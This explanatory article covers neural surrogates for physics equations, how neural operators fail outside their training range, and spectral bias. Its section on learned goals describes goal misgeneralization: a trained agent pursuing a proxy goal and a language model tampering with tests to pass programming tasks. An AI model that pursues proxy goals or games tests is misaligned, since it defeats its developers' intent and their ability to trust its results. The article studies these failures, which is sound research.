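# What extrapolation failures of neural surrogates in physics reveal about how learned goals generalize

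## What are neural surrogates and learned goals, and what does it mean to extrapolate?

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to replace or speed up a numerical simulation of a physical system, such as air flowing over a wing or heat spreading through metal. Engineers want surrogates because simulations are slow. Surrogates also help researchers study how trained networks behave under conditions their training did not cover, because physics supplies the correct answer for those conditions and researchers can measure the network's error. The same problem is harder and matters more for AI agents and language models. What such a system will try to do in a new situation depends on goals and dispositions it acquired in training, and no equation gives the right answer in advance.

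### The heat equation and its solvers

Heat spreading along a thin metal rod is about the simplest process that a surrogate might stand in for. The temperature u depends on the position x along the rod and on the time t, and it obeys

∂u/∂t = α · ∂²u/∂x²

This is a partial differential equation (PDE), an equation that relates the rates at which a quantity changes in time and in space. The left side is how fast a point warms or cools. The right side measures how much hotter or colder the point's surroundings are than the point itself, multiplied by the thermal diffusivity α, which is high for copper and low for steel. Hot spots therefore cool, cold spots warm up, and the temperature profile flattens. Predicting the temperature of a particular rod also requires its temperature along its length at the start (the initial condition) and a rule for its two ends (the boundary conditions), which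 might be in ice water or insulated.

A numerical solver turns all this into arithmetic. The simplest kind marks evenly spaced points on the rod and moves forward in short time steps, updating each point from its neighbours:

new u = old u + r · (left neighbour − 2 · old u + right neighbour), where r = α · (time step) / (spacing)²

With r = 0.25, a point at 60 degrees between two neighbours at 20 degrees drops to 40 degrees in one step. If r exceeds 0.5, the method becomes unstable and errors grow until they overwhelm the answer. Because of this limit, halving the spacing to improve accuracy doubles the number of points and requires time steps a quarter as long, so the work rises eightfold, or 32-fold for a three-dimensional block. Better solvers reduce the trade-off between accuracy and computing time but don't eliminate it.

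One simulation of a rod takes too little computing time to be worth speeding up. Speed matters when a task needs thousands of simulations, such as designing airfoils, an example given in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020). To build a surrogate, someone runs the solver many times beforehand and trains a network on the results. Each new answer then takes only one quick pass through the network. On a fluid-flow problem with a 256 × 256 grid, the paper's network took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a standard solver.

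Ratios like that one should be read with care. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 of them had used a weak baseline. A common fault was to compare the speed of a rough network answer with that of a solver set to much higher accuracy, and they list the Fourier neural operator's headline speed-up as an example. When they reran ten comparisons against stronger baselines, the standard solver won seven, but not the one against the Fourier neural operator. They also list poor accuracy under new parameters as a weakness of networks that standard solvers don't share. The update rule above works for a metal nobody has tried, because α is just a number in the formula, but there is no such guarantee for a network that learned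 from examples.

### Three common designs

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time as input and outputs the temperature there. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, train it to minimise the sum of two errors. The data loss is the average squared difference between the network's output and known values, typically at the start and at the ends of the rod. The equation residual is ∂u/∂t − α · ∂²u/∂x², computed by differentiating the network at many sampled points. The residual would be zero everywhere for the true solution, so training penalises its square and doesn't require the true temperature at those points. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow that develops a sharp front, Raissi and colleagues used 100 known values and 10,000 sampled points and reached a relative error of about 0.07%. A standard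 PINN represents a single solution, so it must be retrained for a rod with a different starting temperature. According to McGreivy and Hakim, PINNs are orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers at solving equations. PINNs have had more success with inverse problems, which involve inferring an equation's parameters or missing measurements from data.

Neural operators learn from solved examples to map an entire input function, such as the starting temperature along the rod, to an entire solution function, so one network can handle a whole family of problems. *DeepONet* (2019) introduced the deep operator network, which splits the job between two sub-networks. The branch net reads the input function at a fixed set of sensor points and outputs p numbers. The trunk net reads a location y and also outputs p numbers. The predicted solution at y is the sum of their products, b₁·t₁(y) + … +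 bₚ·tₚ(y). In *A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning*, Boullé and Townsend (2023) interpret the trunk's outputs as a learned set of basic shapes and the branch's outputs as the amounts in which to mix them. So whatever the input, a trained DeepONet can only output a mixture of the p shapes it learned in training.

The Fourier neural operator (FNO) of Li and colleagues represents its input as a sum of waves. Any temperature profile can be written this way, from slow undulations to fine ripples, and for a rod bent into a closed ring, the heat equation shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on its frequency. An FNO layer has the same form. It converts its input into waves, discards those above a cutoff frequency, multiplies the rest by learned weights, and converts the result back. It then adds a second, local transformation of the input and passes the total through a nonlinear function.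 The original design stacks four layers and keeps 12 frequencies in each direction. Boullé and Townsend point out that the assumptions behind the wave step hold fully only when the domain is periodic and the same physics applies at every point, so they don't fully hold for a rod that is copper at one end and steel at the other.

### What counts as extrapolation

The training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases a model trained on. Suppose a surrogate for the rod trained on metals with α between 1 and 5, in some unit. A prediction for α = 3 is then interpolation, and a prediction for α = 8 is extrapolation. The broader term out-of-distribution (OOD) applies to any input that is rare or absent in the training distribution. If the training metals had clustered between 1 and 2 and between 4 and 5, α = 3 would be OOD, but a prediction for it would still be interpolation.

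With many variables instead of one, the usual definition replaces the range with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this definition quickly stops being useful as the number of variables grows. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will probably land inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. The paper also tested photographs, using the internal features of an image-recognition network. With 10 features, 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 features only 1% did. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because nearly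 all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its boundary. Networks still do well on such test images, so being outside the hull is not enough to make them fail.

A more practical definition names the quantity that leaves its range. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, do this for time: a test point is interpolation if it falls within the time span used in training, and extrapolation if it comes later. In the same spirit Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, observe that shifts in scientific use run along a small number of axes. Four of them recur, and the rod shows why they differ in difficulty:

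- **Parameters.** The metal changes, and with it α. Heat does the same things as before, faster or slower.
- **Boundary conditions.** Ends in ice water drain the rod until it reaches zero degrees, while insulated ends trap the heat, so that the rod settles at its average starting temperature. A network trained only on ice water has never met a solution of the second sort.
- **Resolution.** Someone trains on 64 grid points and asks for 256. The physics is unchanged, but the finer grid can carry ripples that the coarse one had no room for.
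- **Time horizon.** Training covers one minute and the question concerns the tenth. A PINN simply takes a larger t as input. Other surrogates predict one short step and then run repeatedly on their own output, a procedure called a rollout. Small errors can pile up along the way, and they may carry the model into states it never trained on even when the starting state was perfectly ordinary.

Dai and colleagues add that a method can work well under interpolation and then fail under such shifts without warning. The network returns a smooth, plausible temperature profile in both cases.

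### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Two rules can fit the training data equally well and still differ outside it. For example, take four data points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with y equal to x at each. Both y = x and y = x + 0.1·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) fit them exactly, because the added term is zero at all four points.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
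| y = x + 0.1·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 17 | 514 |

At x = 5, the rules give 5 and 17. If we replace 0.1 with any number c, the fit stays perfect, but the prediction at x = 5 becomes 5 + 120c, which can be any number. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with several theories that disagree about cases not yet observed.

Testing on new points from the same range may not show which rule is correct. Between 0 and 3, the two rules in the table never differ by more than 0.1, so with measurement noise of about that size, both could easily pass a modest test set. A fifth exact data point at x = 1.5 would eliminate the second rule, but multiplying its extra term by (x − 1.5) produces a new rule that fits all five points and again diverges from the first outside the range. More data from inside the range can eliminate some simple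 rules, but it cannot determine the answer at x = 5 unless something else restricts which rules are possible.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. A procedure that always picks the lowest-degree polynomial that fits returns y = x. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, loss function and training algorithm. For example, the FNO's wave step builds in the assumption that the same physics holds everywhere, and gradient descent tends to learn slowly varying structure first (the so-called spectral bias). Whether a bias helps depends on the true rule. The lowest-degree procedure is right if that rule is y = x and badly wrong if it is the other one. Knowledge from outside the data can also decide between rules. Anyone who knows that the true curve has no curvature can reject the second rule, and a PINN's equation residual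 is an attempt to bring in such knowledge.

### From rules to goals

Goals can be underdetermined in the same way. A delivery robot might be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to receive more. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever it brings a parcel to the red door, and the red door is at the north end of the corridor in every training building. Pursuing "reach the red door" then earns the same rewards in training as pursuing "reach the north end", just as the two polynomials agree at every data point. In a building with the red door to the south, the two goals would send the robot in opposite directions, and we couldn't tell from its past rewards which way it would go.

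A system's learned goal is the outcome it acts to bring about, whatever its designers intended. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the system has wishes or experiences. A language model answering questions may not steer towards any single outcome, so it is often better described by its propensities, meaning how readily it behaves in a given way, such as cheating or deferring, in a given kind of situation. If a model tampers with the tests in 3 of 100 programming tasks, its measured propensity to cheat on tasks like those is 3%. Using that figure to predict how the model would behave as an accountant is extrapolation.

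The robot could fail in the new building in two ways. It might get stuck on a staircase because it had never seen one, which is a failure of competence. Or it might move easily past the red door and park at the north wall. This second failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defined it and gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, a video-game agent ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training, and ignored the coin itself.

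Their formal test compares the explanation that a system is pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule and has no objective. If the system earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and the goal-directed explanation fits its recorded behaviour better, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. A robot wedged under a staircase would normally not count, because hardly any goal would explain what it is doing.

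Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work in new settings, and there must be a proxy, another objective that correlates with the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Real tasks easily meet both conditions. In their view, whether the system then learns the proxy depends mostly on inductive bias. They also argue that this failure may be more dangerous than a loss of skills, which can cause accidents, because a skilled system with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

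Langosco and colleagues note that capability is hard to separate from goal in supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce given answers, as a surrogate does. A network that outputs 17 at x = 5 correctly computes the function it learned, but that function is the wrong one. Whether to call this incompetence or competence at the wrong task is partly a question of wording. With an agent there is usually more evidence, because we can observe its skill at getting around a building separately from its choice of where to go.

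Surrogates, though, can be checked against known correct answers. If the rod's temperature starts as a single sine arch, zero at both ends and highest in the middle, and its ends stay in ice water, the exact solution keeps that shape forever while its height shrinks by the factor e^(−απ²t/L²), where L is the rod's length. The formula holds for every metal and at all times. A researcher can train a network on the first minute, have it predict the tenth, and calculate its error to many decimal places. They can then change the architecture or the training data and measure the effect.

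Nothing comparable exists for goals. The robot's designers can say that they meant the red door, but nobody has written down what a capable AI system should do in many of the situations it will meet, and people who tried might well disagree. An observer has to infer the system's goal from its behavior, and several goals may explain the same behavior. Testing the system in the situation that matters may also be unsafe. So the question is what extrapolation in physics, where a known right answer exists beyond the data, can teach about goals, where no such answer is known.

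## How do neural operators fail outside the range they were trained on?

Researchers usually rate a neural operator by its average error on fresh examples from the training distribution. Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, checked whether that rating still means much after conditions change. The study compared the FNO, a DeepONet-style model and the convolutional neural operator (CNO), which scans its input with small local filters at several scales. Each architecture learned five equations:

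- Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature of a plate with heat sources inside it
- the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes waves that spread out and also act on themselves
- the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow
- the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the value of a financial option before it expires from its payoff at expiry
- the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos

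Shikhman trained 50 copies of each architecture on each equation, using different random seeds, which makes 750 models. The tests then applied up to five kinds of shift without any retraining: parameters beyond the training range, new boundary conditions (for an option, a payoff of a new shape), a finer or coarser grid, a longer rollout, and small disturbances added to the input. A model's degradation factor is its worst error under a shift divided by its ordinary error on the training distribution. A factor of 1 means that the shift did no harm, and a factor of 10 means that the error grew tenfold. Here are the averages for some of the shifts:

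| Equation and shift | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, new grid | 18.42 | 1.88 | 1.05 |
| Poisson, disturbed input | 11.20 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| Poisson, new boundary conditions | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Schrödinger, stronger nonlinearity | 3.87 | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| Schrödinger, new grid | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.20 |
| Navier–Stokes, new viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Navier–Stokes, long rollout | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.14 |
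| Black–Scholes, new payoff | 6.31 | 2.34 | 12.24 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, long rollout | 1.61 | 0.89 | 1.29 |

The FNO had the lowest ordinary error on all five equations, but on Poisson's equation it was by far the least robust model when the grid changed or the input was slightly off. DeepONet had the highest ordinary error on Black–Scholes but was the most robust model there. Shikhman suggests that Poisson solutions are mostly smooth, which suits the FNO's waves until rough local detail matters, and that DeepONet's separate branch net helps it handle unfamiliar payoffs. The paper presents these explanations as consistent with the measurements, not as proven.

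The factor also varied a lot between copies, which the averages don't show. For new payoffs, its standard deviation was 2.0 for DeepONet and 7.8 for the CNO, so two models with the same design and kind of training could respond very differently to the same shift.

The degradation factor makes models with high ordinary error look more robust than they are. If two models have ordinary errors of 1% and 20%, and a shift adds 10 percentage points to both, their factors are 11 and 1.5, even though the first model is still much more accurate. In the results above, the most robust model on Poisson's equation (the CNO) and on Black–Scholes (DeepONet) also had the highest ordinary error on that problem. On Poisson's equation with a new grid, the FNO would still be more accurate than the CNO if its ordinary error were less than about a seventeenth of the CNO's. Part of the reversal therefore comes from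 dividing by a larger ordinary error. This can't explain all of it, because on the Schrödinger equation the FNO had the lowest ordinary error and barely changed on a new grid, while the CNO's error more than doubled.

### New boundary conditions

New option payoffs greatly reduced accuracy in the 750-model test, but new boundary conditions for Poisson's equation had little effect. They had a much larger effect in Shikhman (2026), *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, which trained FNOs to solve Poisson's equation on a square with fixed values along two edges and fixed slopes along the other two. The boundary conditions came from two families of smooth random curves. In the second family, the edge values averaged 0.6 instead of 0 and the slopes were somewhat larger. The equation, the grid and the heat sources stayed the same.

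An FNO trained on the first family had an error of 7.8% on new examples from that family and 48.9% on the second. An FNO trained on the second family had an error of 10.2% on its own family and 60.1% on the first. The network received the boundary values as inputs in every case, so it had the information it needed.

Shikhman also raised or lowered the boundary values in steps, by up to 1.0. The error grew smoothly, and about equally in both directions, as the values moved away from the training average. It also grew steadily when the boundary curves contained finer ripples than in training, and it didn't jump sharply at the edge of the training range in either case.

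The first of these shifts is simple to correct for. If the values along the fixed edges all rise by 0.6 and nothing else changes, the exact solution also rises by 0.6 everywhere, so a person who knew the equation could just add 0.6 to the old answer. The FNO had learned to solve the training problems to within about 8% without learning this rule.

Shikhman attributes the failure to underdetermination. Training penalises errors only on boundary conditions that occur in the training distribution, so neither a bigger network nor more data from that distribution would determine what the operator does elsewhere. The smooth rise in error is compatible with this explanation. Any continuation, even an abrupt one, would fit the training data, but the FNO's inductive bias led to one that drifted gradually from the truth.

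In the same paper, an FNO trained without the boundary values as input had an error close to 100% on both families. For a given pattern of heat sources, its output closely matched the average of the solutions over many boundary conditions. Minimising squared error should produce this average when the inputs don't distinguish the cases, but the average is generally not the solution for a particular plate.

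These experiments cover one equation, one architecture and one random seed. The reference solver also ran for a fixed 320 iterations, which is probably too few to converge on a 64 × 64 grid. That could distort the errors, but it also affects the tests within each family, where the errors were about 8% and 10%. It therefore can't explain errors of 49% and 60%. Other designs may do better. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) reports beating its baselines on boundary values between 10 and 15 in size after training on values up to 10.

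### New parameters

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), puts the FNO's error at about 1–2% for interpolation and 10–20% for extrapolation to physical parameters outside the training range. It credits both figures to the original FNO paper by Li and colleagues, but the main experiments in that paper don't support the second. Li and colleagues trained and tested a separate network at each viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flow), so their results don't measure extrapolation in viscosity. With 1,000 training examples, the errors were about 1% for the most viscous fluid and 16–19% for the two thinner ones, whose flow is harder to predict. With 10,000 examples, the error at the middle viscosity fell to about 8%.

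The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the survey's core content, which the human authors then checked. Claude may have misclassified the harder fluids as outside the training range. Whatever the cause, the 10–20% figure shouldn't serve as a rule of thumb.

A direct test gives a much larger loss. Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, used the fluid benchmark of Li and colleagues but trained networks at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at another. The Reynolds number compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity, and flows at higher numbers have finer, more persistent swirls. Each network received ten frames of a flow and predicted the next ten by rollout.

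| Method | Error at Reynolds number 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last frame | 61.1% |
| FNO | 46.7% |
| Copy what followed the most similar training frame | 41.0% |
| U-Net | 34.7% |

At the training Reynolds number, the FNO's error had been 1.1% and the U-Net's about 3%. (A U-Net is a convolutional network that works at several scales, with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the coarse ones.) So the FNO went from being more accurate than the U-Net to doing worse than a lookup in the training data. Multiplying its outputs by the best constant only reduced its error to 46.4%, so it wasn't just predicting the right changes at the wrong strength. At a Reynolds number of 100,000, a hundredfold shift, the FNO's error was 63.1%, barely better than the 64.9% from repeating the last frame.

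The comparison between the two networks isn't quite even, because the U-Net had about 17 times as many parameters and Shi attributes roughly three points of its advantage to training settings. The comparison also covers only one benchmark.

A new viscosity did almost no harm in the 750-model test, possibly because those networks received the viscosity as an input, whereas Shi's received only the flow and had trained at one viscosity. The shifts may also have differed in size. And Shikhman trained each fluid model on only 128 examples, so a high ordinary error could be keeping the ratio near 1.

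Leaving the training range can make a problem easier. In *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots*, Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained operators to predict the shape of a flexible robot arm that bends when tendons pull on it. The operators predicted the shape from the arm's design (length, thickness, stiffness and tendon layout) and the tendon tensions. The researchers trained them on 80,000 examples, then tested them on arms whose parameters all lay up to 20% above the top of their training ranges, in bands 5 percentage points wide.

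Accuracy improved in the first band, up to 5% outside the training range, in some cases from about 90% to 97%. Frieden and colleagues found that the new arms were often stiffer, so they bent less and their shapes were easier to predict. Most of the models then became less accurate as the shift grew. The plain DeepONet's error rose at first but then levelled off, and was the lowest of all at the largest shifts. A variant that predicts the arm's centre line and orientation, instead of the tendon positions, had been more accurate inside the range but became the least accurate model. The researchers suspect that the step that turns its raw output into a valid rotation amplifies errors.

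This result covers only designs beyond one corner of the design space, where all the parameters are high. Arms thinner and softer than any in training might have given a very different curve.

### New grids

A neural operator can accept a finer grid than the one it was trained on, and Li and colleagues presented this as one of the FNO's main advantages. They trained an FNO on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it on a 256 × 256 grid, which they called zero-shot super-resolution because the training included no fine-grid data. They also reported that the FNO's error stayed constant across resolutions, but in those benchmarks they trained and tested each model on the same grid.

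*The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) separates two effects of using a finer grid. The grid samples the same pattern at more points, and it can also represent finer waves. A grid with 16 points along each side can represent waves of at most 8 cycles. On that grid, a wave of 13 cycles is indistinguishable from one of 3 because both have the same values at all 16 points, an effect known as aliasing. A network trained on that grid therefore has no usable data about waves of more than 8 cycles.

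The researchers first changed only the number of grid points, which looks like mere interpolation, using filtered data on fluid seeping through a porous material. FNOs produced spurious fine ripples on the new grids, though neither the training nor the test inputs contained any. The researchers then tested extrapolation by fixing the grid at 128 points per side and changing only how fine the ripples in the data were. Errors rose as the test data moved away from the training data.

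The size of the problem depended on the equation. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that when both things changed together, losses varied across test grids by factors of 1 for the porous material, 2 for Burgers' equation and 10 for Navier–Stokes. Mixing several resolutions in the training data helped considerably. A later paper, *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (2026), proves an impossibility result and illustrates it with FNO failures, though it notes that many studies have reported successes. The failures and successes are compatible if the successful cases had little fine detail to miss. Li and colleagues claimed resolution independence only "as long as all relevant information is resolved".

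Fine detail can increase a neural operator's error even when the grid stays the same. In *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, Xie and Luo (2026) found that the FNO's error on a wave equation rose sharply when inputs had higher frequencies than in training. DeepONet's error rose less but was higher overall, the same trade-off as on Poisson's equation.

### Long rollouts

How far the small errors of a rollout can pile up depends on what each step does to the errors already made. Suppose that one step of the surrogate is wrong by at most e, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a step can stretch the gap between two input states. After one step, the prediction is off by at most e. The second step starts from that slightly wrong state and stretches the existing gap to at most L·e, and it also adds a new error of at most e. The total is then at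 most e + L·e. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so after m steps the error is at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1))

Shikhman proves this bound and uses it to interpret the rollout tests. With e = 0.01, it gives:

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

All three surrogates are equally accurate over one step. If L is below 1, old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. (The survey by Zhang and colleagues states a looser bound and concludes from it that errors grow exponentially for any L above zero, which the first row of the table contradicts.)

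This is an upper bound, and real errors may be much smaller because they can partly cancel and few of them will lie in the direction the network stretches most. A large L is not always a defect, since nearby states in a chaotic system move apart and an accurate surrogate must therefore have an L above 1. For the cooling rod with its ends in ice water, differences shrink over time, so a surrogate that amplified them would be wrong about the physics.

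The bound also assumes that e and L hold for every state in the rollout. Once the rollout drifts outside the training distribution, the error per step may exceed e, in which case the bound no longer applies.

In the stress test, long rollouts of fluid flow roughly tripled the error of all three architectures. On the chaotic equation, the FNO had the lowest ordinary error and the highest degradation factor. According to the paper's discussion, all three models degraded on this equation, but its table lists a degradation factor of 0.89 for DeepONet, which means its error was slightly lower than its ordinary error.

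Shi measured how much of the error at a new Reynolds number comes from drift. One method uses a trained encoder to find the stored training frame most similar to the current prediction, then applies the change that followed that frame. Its error was 38.3%, which fell to 26.5% when Shi used the true current state to find the match. Drift therefore accounted for nearly a third of this method's error.

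### What accuracy inside the range predicts

Low error on held-out examples is good evidence that an operator will do well on more examples from the same distribution, but poor evidence about which of two operators will do better after a shift. The Reynolds number experiments included a third network, a convolutional one without the U-Net's shortcuts. Its error at the training Reynolds number was 1.3%, less than half the U-Net's, but it rose to 48.8% at the higher Reynolds number, worse than the FNO's.

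Comparing networks of different designs doesn't show whether making a given network more accurate would help it under a shift. Shi trained one U-Net for 10 passes through the data and then for 50. Its error at the training Reynolds number fell from 3.32% to 1.47%, but its error at ten times that number was 33.86% both times, so all of the extra accuracy was specific to the training conditions. This was one network with one random seed, but it is a cleaner comparison than any between architectures.

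More accurate operators are not generally more fragile. The FNO was the most accurate on every equation and also among the most stable in several tests, and some of the reversals in the 750-model test come from dividing by a small ordinary error. How accuracy inside the training range relates to accuracy outside it depends on the equation and on what changes. For the same reason, passing one test outside the range is weak evidence that an operator will pass another. On the Schrödinger equation, the FNO's error rose by 2% on a new grid but nearly quadrupled when the strength of the nonlinearity left the training range.

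## What does a network's preference for low frequencies explain?

Many neural operator failures involve fine detail. The FNO's error rose when its inputs contained finer ripples than its training data, and when fluids had smaller swirls. Researchers often attribute such failures to spectral bias, the preference for slowly varying structure. The theory predicts how the number of training steps needed to learn a ripple grows as the ripple gets finer. Spectral bias accounts for much of surrogates' error in fine detail, but it doesn't explain why an FNO went wrong when boundary values simply rose by a constant.

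### Fourier modes and the order of learning

A Fourier mode is a wave of a single frequency. On an interval of length 1, the mode sin(2πkx) completes k full cycles, and k is its wavenumber. A function's spectrum is the list of amplitudes of the modes that add up to it. A network's error also has a spectrum. If the error is 0.5·sin(2πx) + 0.1·sin(30πx), it lies in modes 1 and 15, and we can track the two parts separately during training.

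In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest, so it wasn't simply reducing the largest errors first. When the researchers made small random changes to a trained network's weights, the high-frequency parts of its output suffered most. They concluded that fine detail depends on weights being closely tuned to one another, which is true of only a small share of possible settings.

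This bias often helps. In a digit-recognition task, Rahaman and colleagues added wave-shaped noise to the training answers. High-frequency noise hardly affected the best score on clean validation data, because the network learned the true pattern well before the noise, but low-frequency noise made that score clearly worse. Stopping training early therefore keeps the low-frequency pattern and leaves out most of the high-frequency noise, which helps when the high-frequency part really is noise.

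### Why fine waves take longer

The usual explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that measures how much a training step that corrects the output at one input x′ also moves the output at another input x. To compute it, we differentiate the network's output f at both inputs with respect to every weight θᵢ, and add up the products:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂θᵢ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

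Let e be the list of the network's errors at the training points, K the table of kernel values between those points, and η the learning rate. When training minimises squared error, one small step of gradient descent changes the errors by

change in e = −η K e

Multiplying by K generally mixes the errors at different points. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of K, only change in size: K multiplies each one by a number λ, its eigenvalue. An error with such a pattern therefore loses a fraction ηλ of itself at every step, and repeating this for t steps gives

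remaining error in mode k ≈ initial error × exp(−η λₖ t)

*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) sets out this derivation. It treats K as fixed during training, which is accurate for extremely wide networks and small learning rates. When the training points lie evenly around a circle and K depends only on the angle between them, the eigenvectors are the Fourier modes. Shrinking the error in mode k to a fraction ε of its initial size takes ln(1/ε)/(ηλₖ) steps, so modes with larger eigenvalues are learned first.

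In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) derived the eigenvalues for two-layer networks on a circle, using the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency should take about a hundred times as long to learn. In experiments on four networks, the learning time grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15. Two of those networks were deep, which the derivation doesn't cover, so the agreement is better evidence than a test on shallow networks alone.

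A more recent example comes from Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*. The target was a sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude:

sin(2πx) + sin(6πx) + sin(14πx) + sin(30πx)

The waves have wavenumbers k = 1, 3, 7 and 15. The network had four layers with 128 hidden units and the smooth activation tanh. Its measured eigenvalues fell as k^(−2.01). With exact 1/k² decay, the k = 15 wave would take 15² = 225 times as many iterations as the k = 1 wave, but it took 158 times as many. The kernel account is about right on the size of the effect but overstates it by about 40%, perhaps because the kernel of such a narrow network changes during training.

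Duraisamy's general rule of 1/k² for smooth activations is doubtful. In *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that for very wide two-layer tanh networks with data spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. For ReLU, they follow a power law. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) found a roughly exponential fall for another smooth activation.

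The measured exponent of 2.01 may come from how Duraisamy estimated the eigenvalues, by calculating the kernel's response to waves on an interval with two ends. These waves are generally not eigenvectors on such an interval. Integrating by parts shows that the response of almost any smooth kernel to a fine sine wave then falls as 1/k², however fast the true eigenvalues fall. The factor of 158 was observed directly and doesn't depend on this estimate. But for much finer waves, 1/k² could greatly underestimate how long a tanh network will need.

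### What width, data and training time can change

Making a network wider doesn't remove the bias. As the width grows, the kernel approaches a fixed limit whose eigenvalues also fall off. Extra width can raise all the eigenvalues together and speed up every mode, but the ratio between λ₁ and λ₁₅ stays about the same.

Adding data has a similar limit. More samples improve accuracy on the waves a network already resolves, and a denser grid can represent waves that a coarse one can't. But once the data contain a wave, more samples of it don't raise its eigenvalue relative to those of other waves. As Duraisamy puts it, more data can't create a training signal for modes whose eigenvalue is effectively zero.

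Longer training helps a network learn higher frequencies, but slowly. If eigenvalues fall as 1/k², where k is the wavenumber, the highest wavenumber learned to a given accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of training steps. In a turbulent flow whose largest swirls are 10,000 times the size of its smallest, the smallest would take 100 million times as long to learn.

Changing the network's design can weaken the bias towards low frequencies much more. *From Frequency Bias to Spectral Balance* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sum of three sine waves with networks of different depths. A two-layer ReLU network learned the slowest wave much sooner than the fastest. Networks with four and six layers reduced the error for all three waves to about 0.01 within 2,000 iterations. A sine activation with larger starting weights in the first layer nearly eliminated the bias. The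 bias is still a strong default of common networks.

The optimizer also affects spectral bias. Plain gradient descent and Adam use only the slope of the loss, and *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) attributes spectral bias to this whole class of optimizers. Second-order optimizers also use the curvature of the loss, which lets them speed up learning in directions where progress is slow. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for linear equations, they can bring the learning speeds of any fixed, finite set of leading modes closer together, but no such guarantee covers the infinitely many finer modes.

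In *RepNN* (2026), switching from Adam to an approximately second-order optimizer cut the error of a modified DeepONet from 0.015 to 0.0015 on a problem with rapid oscillations. The same switch cut an FNO's error only from 0.028 to 0.025. The FNO may have improved less because its layers discard frequencies above a cutoff, and no optimizer can train weights for those frequencies.

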